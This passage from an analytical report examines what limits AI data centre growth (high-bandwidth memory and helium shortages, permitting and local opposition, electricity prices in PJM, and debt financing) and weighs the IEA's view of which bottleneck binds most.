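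The actual gain will be smaller. The new stacks use a later generation of dies, which hold more data, so the shorter stacks lose less than a third of their capacity. Those dies are also larger, according to Samsung, so fewer fit on a wafer. Building 21 million accelerators instead of 14 million would also take 50% more packaging, which is in short supply too. The redesign still shows that a component shortage is a less rigid constraint than a lack of grid connections, because engineers can redesign an accelerator to use less memory, but developers can't make a similar adjustment for a missing grid connection.

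### Why new supply takes about two years

A memory manufacturer first has to build a cleanroom, a large hall with almost no dust in the air, because one particle can ruin a chip. It then installs the machines, which have their own waiting lists, and adjusts hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work. Customers also have to test the new chips before buying them in bulk.

These steps take a long time even for an experienced company like TSMC. In October 2026 it announced another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre chips, and it expects to start mass production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. It has finished building its second factory in Arizona and is installing the machines, but production will start only in the third quarter of 2027. Full output will come later at both factories.

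Some extra memory will arrive sooner from factories that already exist. SK hynix plans to have its M15X plant, which will make the latest generation of HBM, running at full capacity by the end of 2026, according to Yang (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Its first factory at Yongin will increase production in 2027. Micron expects to invest $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into new buildings that will mainly add to supply from 2028.

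New factories may also add less memory than earlier ones did. SK hynix says that it is getting harder to fit more data onto each wafer by shrinking the circuits, and that HBM needs more production steps. Kwon's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026) reports that Samsung made a similar point about the next two generations of HBM, which have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring.

Like the makers of gas turbines, memory manufacturers have reason to fear building too much. The industry has had repeated gluts, most recently in 2023, when it lost billions of dollars. To reduce that risk, manufacturers now ask customers to sign multi-year agreements. SK hynix has signed them with 14 large customers, usually for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. Micron has 26 agreements, under which customers must pay whether or not they take the chips. Micron's customers have committed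 $32 billion in advance, mostly in cash deposits.

The manufacturers could afford to invest more. SK hynix plans to return 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, compared with at least 40 trillion won of investment in new capacity this year. Much of the money for shareholders comes from one-off gains on its stake in another memory company. SK hynix intends to invest significantly more in 2027. More money would not open the factories already under construction much sooner, but it could increase supply in 2029 and 2030.

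### Will the shortage last beyond 2027?

The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027, a date it took from a 2025 forecast by the market research firm IDC. The manufacturers' statements in autumn 2026 support this and suggest that the shortage will last longer:

| Manufacturer | Sales so far | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, 30 September | more than 75% of 2027 output | tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |
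| SK hynix, 28 October | long-term contracts for more than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | short until 2030 |
| Samsung, 29 October | all of its HBM for 2027 | tight through 2028 |

SK hynix also described its HBM and other DRAM as "effectively sold out" until 2029. That includes supplies it is still negotiating, so customers could decide not to buy some of them.

All three companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Their sales are therefore better evidence of a long shortage than their forecasts. A technology company that pays a large deposit for memory to be delivered in 2028 presumably expects memory to be scarce then, and it usually knows its own plans better than any analyst does. TSMC also expects strong demand for years, so it is building three more factories for its 3-nanometre generation of chips, although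 it normally stops adding capacity for a generation once it reaches its target.

SK hynix's claim that customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply deserves more scepticism. A buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to order twice as much, just as developers apply for more grid connections than they need. SK hynix says the requests are based on specific purchasing plans, but if each buyer has padded its plan, much of the excess demand will disappear once memory becomes easier to get. Deposits and compulsory payments should discourage over-ordering more than the fees for joining the Texas grid queue do, though they apply only to signed contracts.

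The forecasts have also changed quickly. In October 2025, SK hynix expected supply to remain tight through 2027, according to Asiae's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, it expected the shortage to last three years longer. Because the company badly underestimated demand in 2025, its newer forecast could also be wrong, this time by overestimating demand.

Despite record profits, SK hynix's shares in late October were just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow because of delays in building data centres and worries about returns. South Korea's central bank estimated that the country's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than forecast if the large US technology companies cut back.

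A shortage of power could therefore end the shortage of memory, since a company that can't power its servers will eventually stop buying chips for them. The chipmakers say this isn't happening yet. TSMC sends its own teams to check construction and power supplies at US data centres, and Wei said in October that the large cloud companies were well prepared. SK hynix expects those companies to increase their investment by more than 60% in 2027 and says the power capacity they have secured will more than double.

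The shortage will probably last until at least late 2027, the date given by the IEA, because few new factories can add much supply before then and customers have already bought most of that year's output. SK hynix's date of 2030 is much less certain. Many factories now under construction will reach high output in 2028 and 2029. If AI spending slows at the same time, the industry could go from shortage to glut within a year or two, as it has before.

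### Helium and the war in the Middle East

Chipmakers also faced a sudden loss of helium in 2026. Helium carries heat away very well and doesn't react with other chemicals. For example, a thin flow of helium behind a wafer cools it without contaminating it while a machine etches circuits into it with hot, electrically charged gas. Other unreactive gases would cost far more, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), and Spencer and colleagues say that none can match helium in making high-performance chips.

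Qatar extracts helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan. Attacks damaged the plants there, and the state producer declared force majeure, which legally excuses a supplier from its contracts because of events beyond its control. The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz also delayed shipments. Reports in March put the cut to annual helium exports at around 14%, but the temporary loss was much larger, at about a third of world production, or roughly everything Qatar had supplied before the war.

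Taiwan was especially exposed because in 2025 Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, up from 46% in 2021 (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). Supply tightened further on 10 July, when China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own users (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026).

The helium shortage does not seem to have seriously harmed chip production. TSMC shipped more wafers between July and September than in the previous quarter. This is better evidence than the memory manufacturers' record revenues, which higher prices could have produced even if output had fallen. TSMC might have shipped still more if helium had been plentiful, but none of the big chipmakers' autumn forecasts depended on the shortage ending.

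At first, chipmakers relied on their stocks and on contracts with suppliers elsewhere. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Chipmakers could also outbid most other users, because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip that sells for thousands of dollars, so some of the shortage has probably fallen on laboratories, hospitals and other buyers with less money.

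About 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off in early November, according to Marketplace. In October the US government had added helium to its list of critical materials because of its role in chipmaking (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). East Asia's chipmakers now depend heavily on American helium, which would be much harder to replace while so much Qatari production is missing.

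## How do permits, local opposition and finance hold projects back?

Officials, judges, voters and lenders can stop a data centre even if all its equipment is available. A transformer shortage delays every buyer, but a county board can refuse a data centre that the next county would welcome. An election can also turn a council against a project within a day, whereas ending a shortage by building a new factory takes years.

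### Why approvals take so long

In the United States, local authorities make most permitting decisions, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. A developer often has to get the land rezoned first. A planning or zoning commission typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation before the elected council or county board decides. The developer then needs approval for a detailed site plan, and may need permits for water use and generator exhaust.

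The power supply needs its own approvals. If the utility has to build a substation or a line, it must find a route and often go through more public hearings. Residents who failed to block the data centre can then oppose the line that would power it.

Plaza 500, a $165 million project in Fairfax County, Virginia, shows how long approval can take. The county's planning commission deferred it indefinitely on 16 November 2022, after residents objected. The developer, Starwood Capital, applied again in February 2024 and won initial approval from the county's elected board that September. But the site also needed a new substation and transmission lines near homes, and residents objected at another public hearing on 5 December 2024. By then, more than two years had passed since the deferral, longer than the one to two years Spencer and colleagues give for delivering a data centre.

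Projects that nobody opposes can also be delayed, because planning offices have more applications than they can handle. Suppose an office can decide ten applications a month and normally receives nine. If data centres raise that to fifteen, the backlog grows by five a month. After a year, 60 applications are waiting, and a new one waits six months for a decision. Applications for housing and power plants are delayed by the same backlog. Hiring more planners helps only slowly, and a rural county may have no one who has assessed a large data centre.

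The US government has tried to speed up permits for data centres, but it has little control over local decisions. The IEA recommends streamlining permit timelines, which local authorities could do by setting themselves deadlines. But a rushed approval may not save much time if opponents challenge it in court.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

The IEA reports that 20 US projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, which found 53 active groups in 17 states campaigning against 30 projects, two thirds of which were blocked or delayed.

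Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, which provides research to AI and other technology firms, according to Exponent (2025). It sells detailed reports on opposition, so it has a commercial interest in opposition seeming important. Its staff search local news, government filings, petitions and social media, with help from language models. They count a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. They count it as delayed if it has fallen behind its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

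These definitions make the totals overstate the effect of opposition. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered about two years up to March 2025, listed $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. One project in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of the blocked total. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024, then announced a similar one in the same area three months later with the mayor's support. The delayed total included a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that the county had already approved. Data Center Watch cautions that power supply, regulation and market conditions also cause delays, so its count is a better measure of how much investment faces opposition than of how much opposition has prevented.

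The computing capacity that the $98 billion represents is also uncertain. The 300 MW planned for the Powhatan project works out at $10,000 per kilowatt. The IEA puts the cost of an AI data centre with its computing equipment at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so the announced price probably left out most of the servers. At $10,000 per kilowatt, all 20 projects would total almost 10 GW, but only 2 to 2.5 GW if their prices included AI servers.

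The newer counts include many more projects, but they are smaller on average:

| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The total for the quarter that the IEA cites was unusually high for its time. It made up nearly two thirds of the $156 billion that Data Center Watch counted in all of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026).

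The number of opposition groups grew even faster than the number of contested projects. Fortune (2026) reported 396 groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. The total then hardly changed, reaching 843 in the second quarter, with groups in every state except Hawaii.

Fewer projects were contested in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, but opposition may not be weakening, because some places now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August without having received a proposal, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). If a developer avoids such a town from the start, no project appears in the count of contested projects.

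McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that, by Relae's separate count, community opposition stopped 16 US projects outright between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Of these 16, local governments formally rejected seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae put the lost investment at $64 billion.

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a $24.7 billion plan by QTS and Compass next to a Civil War battlefield, was one of the largest projects to collapse that quarter. The developers won rezoning, and a judge dismissed a lawsuit against it in October 2024, but the opponents appealed. QTS abandoned its project there in July 2026 after years of protests and litigation, according to S&P Global. If Relae counted the whole plan at its announced value, it made up almost 40% of the $64 billion.

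Even so, most troubled projects are delayed rather than cancelled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database. More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late, for various reasons.

Local opposition has not yet reduced construction. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7.5 GW or so in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported by Data Center Frontier. However, those projects got their permits before most of the opposition groups existed. The refusals of 2026 will mostly affect data centres that would have opened in 2028 or later, and some of those will be built elsewhere.

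### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Residents object to noise, water use and the loss of green space, which mainly affect people living nearby, but higher electricity bills can affect millions who live nowhere near a data centre. The IEA reports that household electricity prices rose faster than inflation in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea between January 2019 and December 2025, so many people were already angry about their bills when the data centres arrived.

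New demand can push prices up or down. Power plants and grids cost much the same whether people use them a lot or a little, and these fixed costs are typically 40% to 60% of the total. Suppose a power system sells 100 TWh a year, with fixed costs of $5 billion and fuel and other running costs of $50 per megawatt-hour:

Before data centres: $5 billion ÷ 100 TWh + $50 = $100 per MWh

If data centres use another 10 TWh and the system has capacity to spare, more customers share the same fixed costs:

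With spare capacity: $5 billion ÷ 110 TWh + $50 ≈ $95 per MWh

If the system needs new plants and lines that cost $1 billion a year, the price rises instead:

With new investment: $6 billion ÷ 110 TWh + $50 ≈ $105 per MWh

PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and its neighbours, has too little spare capacity. In its auctions for future capacity, every winning plant gets the same price. Competition keeps this price low when plants are plentiful, but a shortage can raise it to the cap for all of them, including old plants that would have stayed open for much less. A small increase in expected demand can therefore greatly raise the total cost.

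PJM's independent market monitor calls data centres the primary reason for high capacity prices, according to Energy Central's *Data centers 'primary reason' for high PJM capacity prices*. The monitor estimates that they added $7.3 billion to the cost of the 2026/27 auction, raising the total by 82% to $16.1 billion. Much of the increase came from forecasts of data centres that had not yet opened, and the monitor warned that these forecasts could be badly wrong.

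In July 2026 the price reached the cap for the third auction in a row, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. For the year from June 2028, PJM will pay $325 a day for each megawatt of capacity:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

PJM serves 67 million people, so this comes to about $245 per person. Households will pay less than that on average, partly because businesses pay some of the bill. Another reason is that some utilities have their own plants or contracts that the auction price doesn't affect, as Power Magazine explains. Prices would probably have been higher without the cap, which PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators for four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association.

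High prices have attracted very few of the new power plants they are meant to encourage. The July auction secured only about 525 MW of new capacity, Utility Dive reported, and PJM (2026) says the total secured was 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliable supply. The capacity has to be available less than two years after the auction, but a company that ordered a gas turbine on seeing the price would wait around five years for it. For now, much of the extra money therefore goes to the owners of existing plants. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association made this complaint after the previous auction, in December 2025, according to Utility Dive.

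The IEA's international comparison seems to contradict the market monitor. Spencer and colleagues compared changes in electricity demand and inflation-adjusted retail prices between 2019 and 2024 in US states, EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They found no clear link between the two. Prices generally did not rise more in US states where demand grew more, and in many EU countries prices rose while demand was flat or falling.

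Both findings can be right. The IEA's data end in 2024, while the first auction to reach the cap set prices for the year that began in June 2026. The IEA's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of demand from those of fuel prices, taxes and subsidies, and state averages can hide higher prices near a group of data centres. The comparison is good evidence that growing demand doesn't always raise bills, but it is of little use for judging PJM since 2025, where the market monitor's case is much stronger. The monitor estimates that data centres added $7.3 billion to the cost of one auction, which is closer to what residents are asking about.

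### Making data centres pay

Special tariffs can spare other customers from paying for the lines and substations that a data centre needs. The IEA reports that regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed measures such as deposits in case a data centre never opens, minimum payments for up to 20 years, and fees for leaving early.

For example, a utility might build a $100 million substation for one data centre and plan to recover the cost at $5 million a year for 20 years (ignoring interest). If the data centre closes after six years, $70 million is still unrecovered. Without an exit fee, the utility would have to recover this from other customers or bear the loss itself.

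Other tariffs charge data centres more. Hydro-Québec, which runs the electricity system in the Canadian province of Québec, has proposed a rate for data centres above 5 MW that is about twice what large customers pay now. Microsoft has promised to pay for the electricity infrastructure for its data centres, and several other hyperscalers have signed a voluntary, non-binding pledge with the US government to protect households from such costs.

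Spencer and colleagues think the new tariffs will protect utilities, but are less sure they will protect households. Few states require data centres to pay all the costs they cause. Georgia legislators dropped a proposal to ban utilities from passing these costs on to consumers, choosing more flexible protections instead.

The shortage of power plants raises PJM's capacity price for everyone, so even a tariff that covered the cost of every new line and substation would not have prevented the increase. The market monitor therefore wants new data centres to bring their own generation. This would protect other customers better than a grid tariff, but developers would have to wait for turbines too.

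### Why the largest companies are borrowing

The leading hyperscalers and "neo-clouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) plan capital spending of about $715 billion in 2026, according to the IEA. This is 75% more than they spent in 2025 and more than the whole US energy sector invested in 2024.

Capital spending on this scale will take almost all of the hyperscalers' operating cash, the money left from sales after they pay their staff, suppliers and taxes. Most of that cash comes from established businesses such as advertising, software and cloud computing, which are growing much more slowly than 75% a year. Little will remain for dividends, share buybacks and repaying old debt, so companies that want to keep paying for these have to borrow.

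The years to 2030 will need even more money. The IEA projects spending of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. This covers all data centres worldwide, including those of companies with far less cash than Microsoft or Google. About 80% of it, or $3.1 trillion, is for things other than energy, mainly computing equipment. A grid connection can serve a data centre for decades, but AI chips may need replacing after about five years, so owners may have to raise money for new ones before they have finished paying for the building.

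Data centre owners and operators issued about $182 billion of debt in 2025, up from $92 billion in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. That equals more than 40% of the $715 billion, although companies can also use bonds to repay older debts.

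In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Bank of England warned that financing on this scale makes the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and commitments to buy goods, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). A hyperscaler with a long lease on a data centre, for instance, has to keep paying rent even if it no longer needs the computers. The companies' obligations therefore go far beyond their bonds, though the $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses.

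### Why finance differs from a physical shortage

Lenders can slow construction by charging more interest as well as by refusing loans. If a developer borrowed the full $4.5 billion cost of a 100 MW AI data centre, each extra percentage point of interest would add $45 million a year, more than the $37 million the data centre would spend on electricity at cheap US grid prices. A company willing to pay for expensive onsite power may therefore still cancel a project when interest rates rise.

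Tighter finance is likely to affect smaller companies first. According to the IEA, the stock market value of the neo-clouds rose by 110% between March and October 2025, then fell almost back to its starting point by February 2026. A company whose share price falls has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders may charge it higher interest. The hyperscalers can still pay for a lot of construction themselves, though they may have to cut dividends or share buybacks to do so.

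Developers with customers seem able to raise money for now. A lease with a financially strong company gives lenders some assurance of repayment. In mid-2026, tenants had already leased 80% of the capacity under construction in the main North American markets, and only 1.4% of existing capacity was vacant, according to CBRE figures in Data Center Frontier. Fermi's project in Texas is a better example of how finance stops a project, because it could not raise money without a tenant.

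The IEA discusses finance separately from physical bottlenecks because finance affects how much companies want and can afford to build, while equipment and grid capacity limit how much they can build with the money they have. The agency says growth is sensitive to market sentiment, interest rates and expected returns from AI. One of its lower projections, the Headwinds Case, assumes that AI companies struggle to earn enough from their services and so invest less.

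Finance also has no fixed lead time. Investors can double their lending within a year, as they did in 2025, or stop within weeks, while memory manufacturers need about two years to open a factory however high prices go. More lending would not get transmission lines built much sooner, but a fall in lending would shorten many of the queues, because developers who couldn't borrow would give up their turbine reservations and requests for grid connections.

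## Which bottleneck does the IEA judge most binding?

The IEA doesn't name a single most binding bottleneck. The passages on bottlenecks in its April 2026 report don't rank them, though Spencer and colleagues call both high-end memory and electricity a "binding constraint". One interpretation that reconciles these statements is that memory limits how many AI servers the world can make, while grids limit which sites can switch them on. This holds only while enough sites with power are available somewhere.

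### How the IEA uses the term "binding"

In their discussion of computer equipment, Spencer and colleagues call memory "a binding constraint on the rate of AI server production" worldwide. In a later chapter, on data centres that generate their own power, they call electricity "a binding constraint on deployment" in some areas, where developers can finish a data centre in one to two years but have to wait much longer for the grid.

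The statements therefore differ in scope, because server production is a worldwide total, while deployment happens site by site and only some areas lack grid capacity. Neither passage mentions the other, so the IEA may not have meant readers to compare them.

A chart in the report shows how long six bottlenecks are likely to last: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Kauf showed the same six in June and blamed energy and technology supply chains together for holding back growth. The bottleneck that lasts longest may not be the most binding. For example, a developer who applied for a grid connection seven years ago and receives it in 2026 may then lack only memory. The chart leaves out permits, local opposition and finance, which have no standard duration.

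The IEA's recommendations are mostly about electricity. It wants governments to manage connection queues better, speed up permits, improve demand forecasts, share grid costs fairly and reward flexible data centres, none of which would produce more memory chips. This focus is only weak evidence that the agency considers power a worse bottleneck than memory, because it advises governments on energy, and energy ministries can change the rules for grid connections much more easily than they can get a South Korean company to build a chip factory.

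### One worldwide limit and many local ones

Memory chips are small and valuable, so manufacturers can ship them almost anywhere. Grid capacity is only useful where it is. The amount of AI computing that can start up in a year is therefore:

New AI capacity = the smaller of (servers the industry can make) and (servers that all the ready sites together can power)

Suppose there is enough memory for 25 GW of servers this year, and developers have planned sites for 40 GW. If slow grid connections delay 10 GW of those sites, the other 30 GW can still take every server. The delays affect where the servers are installed, and the developers of the delayed sites lose business to competitors, but the memory supply still limits the world total to 25 GW.

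If grid delays hold up 20 GW instead, only 20 GW of sites are ready, and servers for the other 5 GW go into storage. The grid now limits the world total, so more memory would not raise it.

The interpretation thus depends on how many spare sites there are, and there may not be many. According to Spencer and colleagues, the projects planned at the start of 2026 would at least double the world's data centre capacity if developers built them all. In the Base Case, electricity use also roughly doubles by 2030, which would take about twice the capacity unless data centres used much more of their capacity than they do now. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the capacity due by 2030. If the planned projects only just double capacity, delaying a fifth of them would leave too little to meet the Base Case.

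Developers will add to these plans, though. A data centre takes one to two years to deliver, so many of those that will open in 2029 or 2030 have probably not been announced. The pipeline also covers only hyperscale and colocation data centres, not those that other companies build for themselves. There are probably enough sites for the servers the industry can make in 2026 and 2027, but this is less certain for later years.

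Spencer and colleagues allow that electricity could reduce the world total, not just move projects from one place to another. In their Headwinds Case, data centres are delayed by problems with electricity supply, along with local constraints and weak revenue from AI.

### What the IEA's demand model shows

The IEA's projections start with figures from the market research firm Omdia on how many servers manufacturers have shipped and are expected to ship over the next five years. The number of accelerators matters most because servers that contain them use so much power.

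In the Base Case, annual shipments of accelerators grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. By then, data centres add about 20 GW of servers with accelerators a year, not counting cooling or conventional servers. If the power per accelerator stayed the same, shipments in 2025 would have been:

20 GW ÷ 2.2 ≈ 9 GW

If annual server shipments grew steadily from 9 to 20 GW, they would total about 75 GW between 2026 and 2030. Over that period, the annual electricity use of AI-focused data centres rises from roughly 150 to 465 TWh. That increase of about 315 TWh equals an average draw of 36 GW, so each gigawatt of servers shipped adds only about half a gigawatt to average demand. This is plausible because servers rarely run at full power, some replace older ones, and those that arrive late in 2030 use little electricity that year.

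Spencer and colleagues call the memory ceiling of 25 GW a year "broadly in line" with the Base Case. But with steady growth, shipments would be 11 GW in 2026 and 12 GW in 2027, about half the ceiling. The IEA may expect shipments to rise quickly at first and then level off, or the 25 GW figure may include equipment that the 20 GW figure excludes.

Either way, the memory ceiling is high enough for the Base Case and restricts only growth well above it. This agrees with the executive summary, where the IEA says that bottlenecks make "more aggressive near-term scenarios" less likely.

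The model supports the interpretation less strongly than it appears to. The calculation starts from server shipments, so a change in chip supply affects the result directly, but a change in grid capacity affects it only if the analysts adjust for it. If companies stored servers for a year because they had no power, a model based on shipments would overestimate electricity use. Grid problems can still influence the figures indirectly, since a company that expects to lack power will order fewer servers, and Omdia's forecasts should reflect that. But an analyst who started from grid connections and worked towards servers might well conclude that electricity is the main limit on growth.

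### Why the projection for 2030 hardly changed

The IEA uses four cases because nobody can predict AI demand, efficiency and bottlenecks reliably for five years or more:

| Case | Main assumptions | Change since the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply chains | 950 TWh in 2030 instead of 945 |
| Lift-Off | Stronger demand for AI; chip and energy equipment makers expand, and connection times improve | Closer to the Base Case in the near term |
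| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weak AI revenue, local and electricity supply problems | Separates from the Base Case later |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI and digital services as in the Base Case, but less energy per task | Separates from the Base Case later |

In the High Efficiency Case, companies use smaller models where they are good enough, make all models more efficient, and may run more AI on or near users' devices.

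Spencer and colleagues left the Base Case almost unchanged because they thought worsening shortages and the need for outside finance would offset the investment boom. *The IEA Weighs in*, written by a peer reviewer, instead interprets the small change as a sign that the AI boom is holding steady. The IEA's explanation is more informative, because a projection can stay the same even when the forces behind it have changed a lot.

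The bottlenecks don't make growth slow. Going from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030 takes average growth of 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. In absolute terms, growth speeds up:

(950 − 485) ÷ 5 = 93 TWh a year, compared with about 70 TWh in 2025

Even with every shortage described in this report, the IEA expects the annual increase in data centres' electricity use to be about a third larger than it was in 2025.

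The 2025 Lift-Off Case projected that data centre electricity use would triple from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 1,245 TWh in 2030. Reaching that level from 485 TWh in 2025 would require adding 152 TWh a year, more than twice that year's increase.

The Base Case ratio of servers to electricity gives a rough idea of the memory this would take. The extra 295 TWh is an average draw of about 34 GW. If AI data centres used all of it, their average draw would rise by 70 GW instead of 36 GW, and manufacturers would have to ship about 145 GW of servers over five years instead of 75 GW. That is 29 GW a year, above the 25 GW that current memory production can support.

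The old Lift-Off Case isn't impossible, because the ceiling applies only through 2027 and designers can use less memory per accelerator. But manufacturers would have to reach 25 GW immediately and then average about 32 GW a year from 2028 to 2030, and enough sites would need power in time. These requirements help explain why the IEA has moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years.

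The cases diverge further after 2030. By then, new chip factories, turbine production lines and transmission lines should have eased the shortages, and people may be using AI for many more energy-intensive tasks. Spencer and colleagues therefore think electricity use is more likely to exceed their central projection in the 2030s than before 2030.

### How electricity use could surge while bottlenecks tightened

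Judging by lead times, the shortages that worsened in 2025 probably had little effect on electricity use that year.

Developers of data centres that opened in mid-2025 had typically started construction in 2023 or 2024 and ordered transformers in 2022 or 2023, before the shortages of 2025 could delay them.

The servers were the most recent purchase and the most exposed to new shortages. But memory became a binding constraint only in the second half of the year, and manufacturers were still selling from stock for part of that time.

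Annual totals also respond slowly to changes late in the year. A server that starts up on 1 July 2024 runs for six months in 2024 and twelve in 2025, so it adds to growth in 2025 even if nobody installs anything that year. If companies install servers at a constant rate, half of each year's growth in electricity use comes from servers they installed the year before.

Servers installed in the second half of 2025 ran for only three months of that year on average. At a constant rate of installation, they would account for:

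½ of the year's servers × ¼ of a year = ⅛ of the growth

If the memory shortage prevented a fifth of those installations, it would have reduced growth in 2025 by 2.5%, or less than 2 TWh out of 70 TWh, and lowered the growth rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The effect could be somewhat larger because installations were speeding up, but it would still be hard to detect in an estimate as uncertain as the IEA's.

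Electricity use can also grow without new grid connections, since many owners still had reserved capacity they could use for more servers. Companies may also have used their existing servers more heavily. Spencer and colleagues report that major AI providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier.

New construction contributed too. Satellite images show that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to doubling every year. The electricity use of all AI-focused data centres grew more slowly, by 50% in 2025. The newest sites started from a small base, and some of them probably have many servers still to install.

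The 17% growth was in line with the IEA's April 2025 projection. That makes sense for a model based on server shipments, since many of the servers that would raise electricity use in 2025 had already been shipped or ordered by then.

If this explanation is right, the memory shortage should first show up in the figures for 2026 and 2027, and the growing grid connection delays somewhat later.

### Other judgements of what is scarcest

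Some commentators ranked the bottlenecks more clearly than the IEA did. Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI* took the agency's 2025 report as a warning that grid capacity, rather than chips, may be the real constraint on AI. That was reasonable in 2025, when the IEA had estimated how much data centre capacity grid constraints could delay and the memory shortage had not begun. It is harder to defend for 2026 because memory prices have risen about tenfold and manufacturers have sold most of next year's output.

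The chipmakers TSMC and SK hynix take the opposite view and are confident about their customers' power supplies. Both companies want investors to believe that demand for chips will last, so chip buyers' behaviour is better evidence. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion in advance, which would be strange if they expected to lack the power to run the chips. They could still be mistaken about when their sites will get power.

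SemiAnalysis, which expects onsite generation to supply most new US data centres from 2028, considers the grid much less of an obstacle than the IEA does. But the 84 GW of US additions it forecasts by 2030 would need far more memory than the industry makes now. Memory supply currently limits AI servers worldwide to less than a third of that capacity. Even if cooling and conventional servers made up a third of the 84 GW, the remaining 56 GW would be more than twice the limit. If developers can get around the grid, as SemiAnalysis expects, memory becomes a more important constraint.

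Share prices are another kind of evidence, because the owners of a scarce input can charge more for it. Between March and October 2025, almost all companies in the AI supply chain gained value. According to Spencer and colleagues, the leading chip designers became about $2.5 trillion more valuable, the hyperscalers $2 trillion and the chip manufacturers $0.7 trillion. Over the next four months, the valuations of the designers and hyperscalers stagnated, while those of the manufacturers kept rising.

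General enthusiasm for AI would have lifted all three groups. The difference suggests that investors expected manufacturing capacity to stay scarce and profitable, and the IEA interprets it the same way. This evidence applies only to early 2026, because SK hynix's shares lost about half their value later in the year.

Grid connections have no comparable market price. Grid operators mostly allocate them through a queue, so scarcity leads to longer waits instead of higher prices. The extra cost of onsite power, about $0.9 billion a year for a 1 GW data centre, gives a rough idea of what a connection is worth to developers.

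The cost of scarce memory is similar. At about 110 GB of high-bandwidth memory per kilowatt, a gigawatt of AI servers needs 110 million GB. Each $10 increase in the price per gigabyte adds $1.1 billion, though the owner pays this only once for each set of servers. Both sums are small compared with the $40 billion to $50 billion cost of a 1 GW AI data centre. Developers will pay for either input if they can get it, so prices show that both are scarce but not which is scarcer.

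Low vacancy rates support the view that shortages of power and buildings are limiting growth. Only 1.4% of existing capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in mid-2026. If a lack of chips were the only problem, data centre owners would probably have had more trouble finding tenants. However, a tenant can lease a building long before its servers arrive, so a low vacancy rate doesn't prove that every leased building is full of servers.

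This evidence suggests, but only narrowly, that memory is the main worldwide constraint in 2026 and 2027. Grid delays could become the main constraint around 2028, when new factories and shorter memory stacks should let the industry make more accelerators. A transmission line takes four to eight years to build, so many of the lines that developers need in 2028 will be ready only if construction has already started. In the example with 40 GW of planned sites, raising the memory ceiling from 25 to 37.5 GW would add only 5 GW of new capacity if grid delays limited the ready sites to 30 GW.

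### The World Energy Outlook of November 2026

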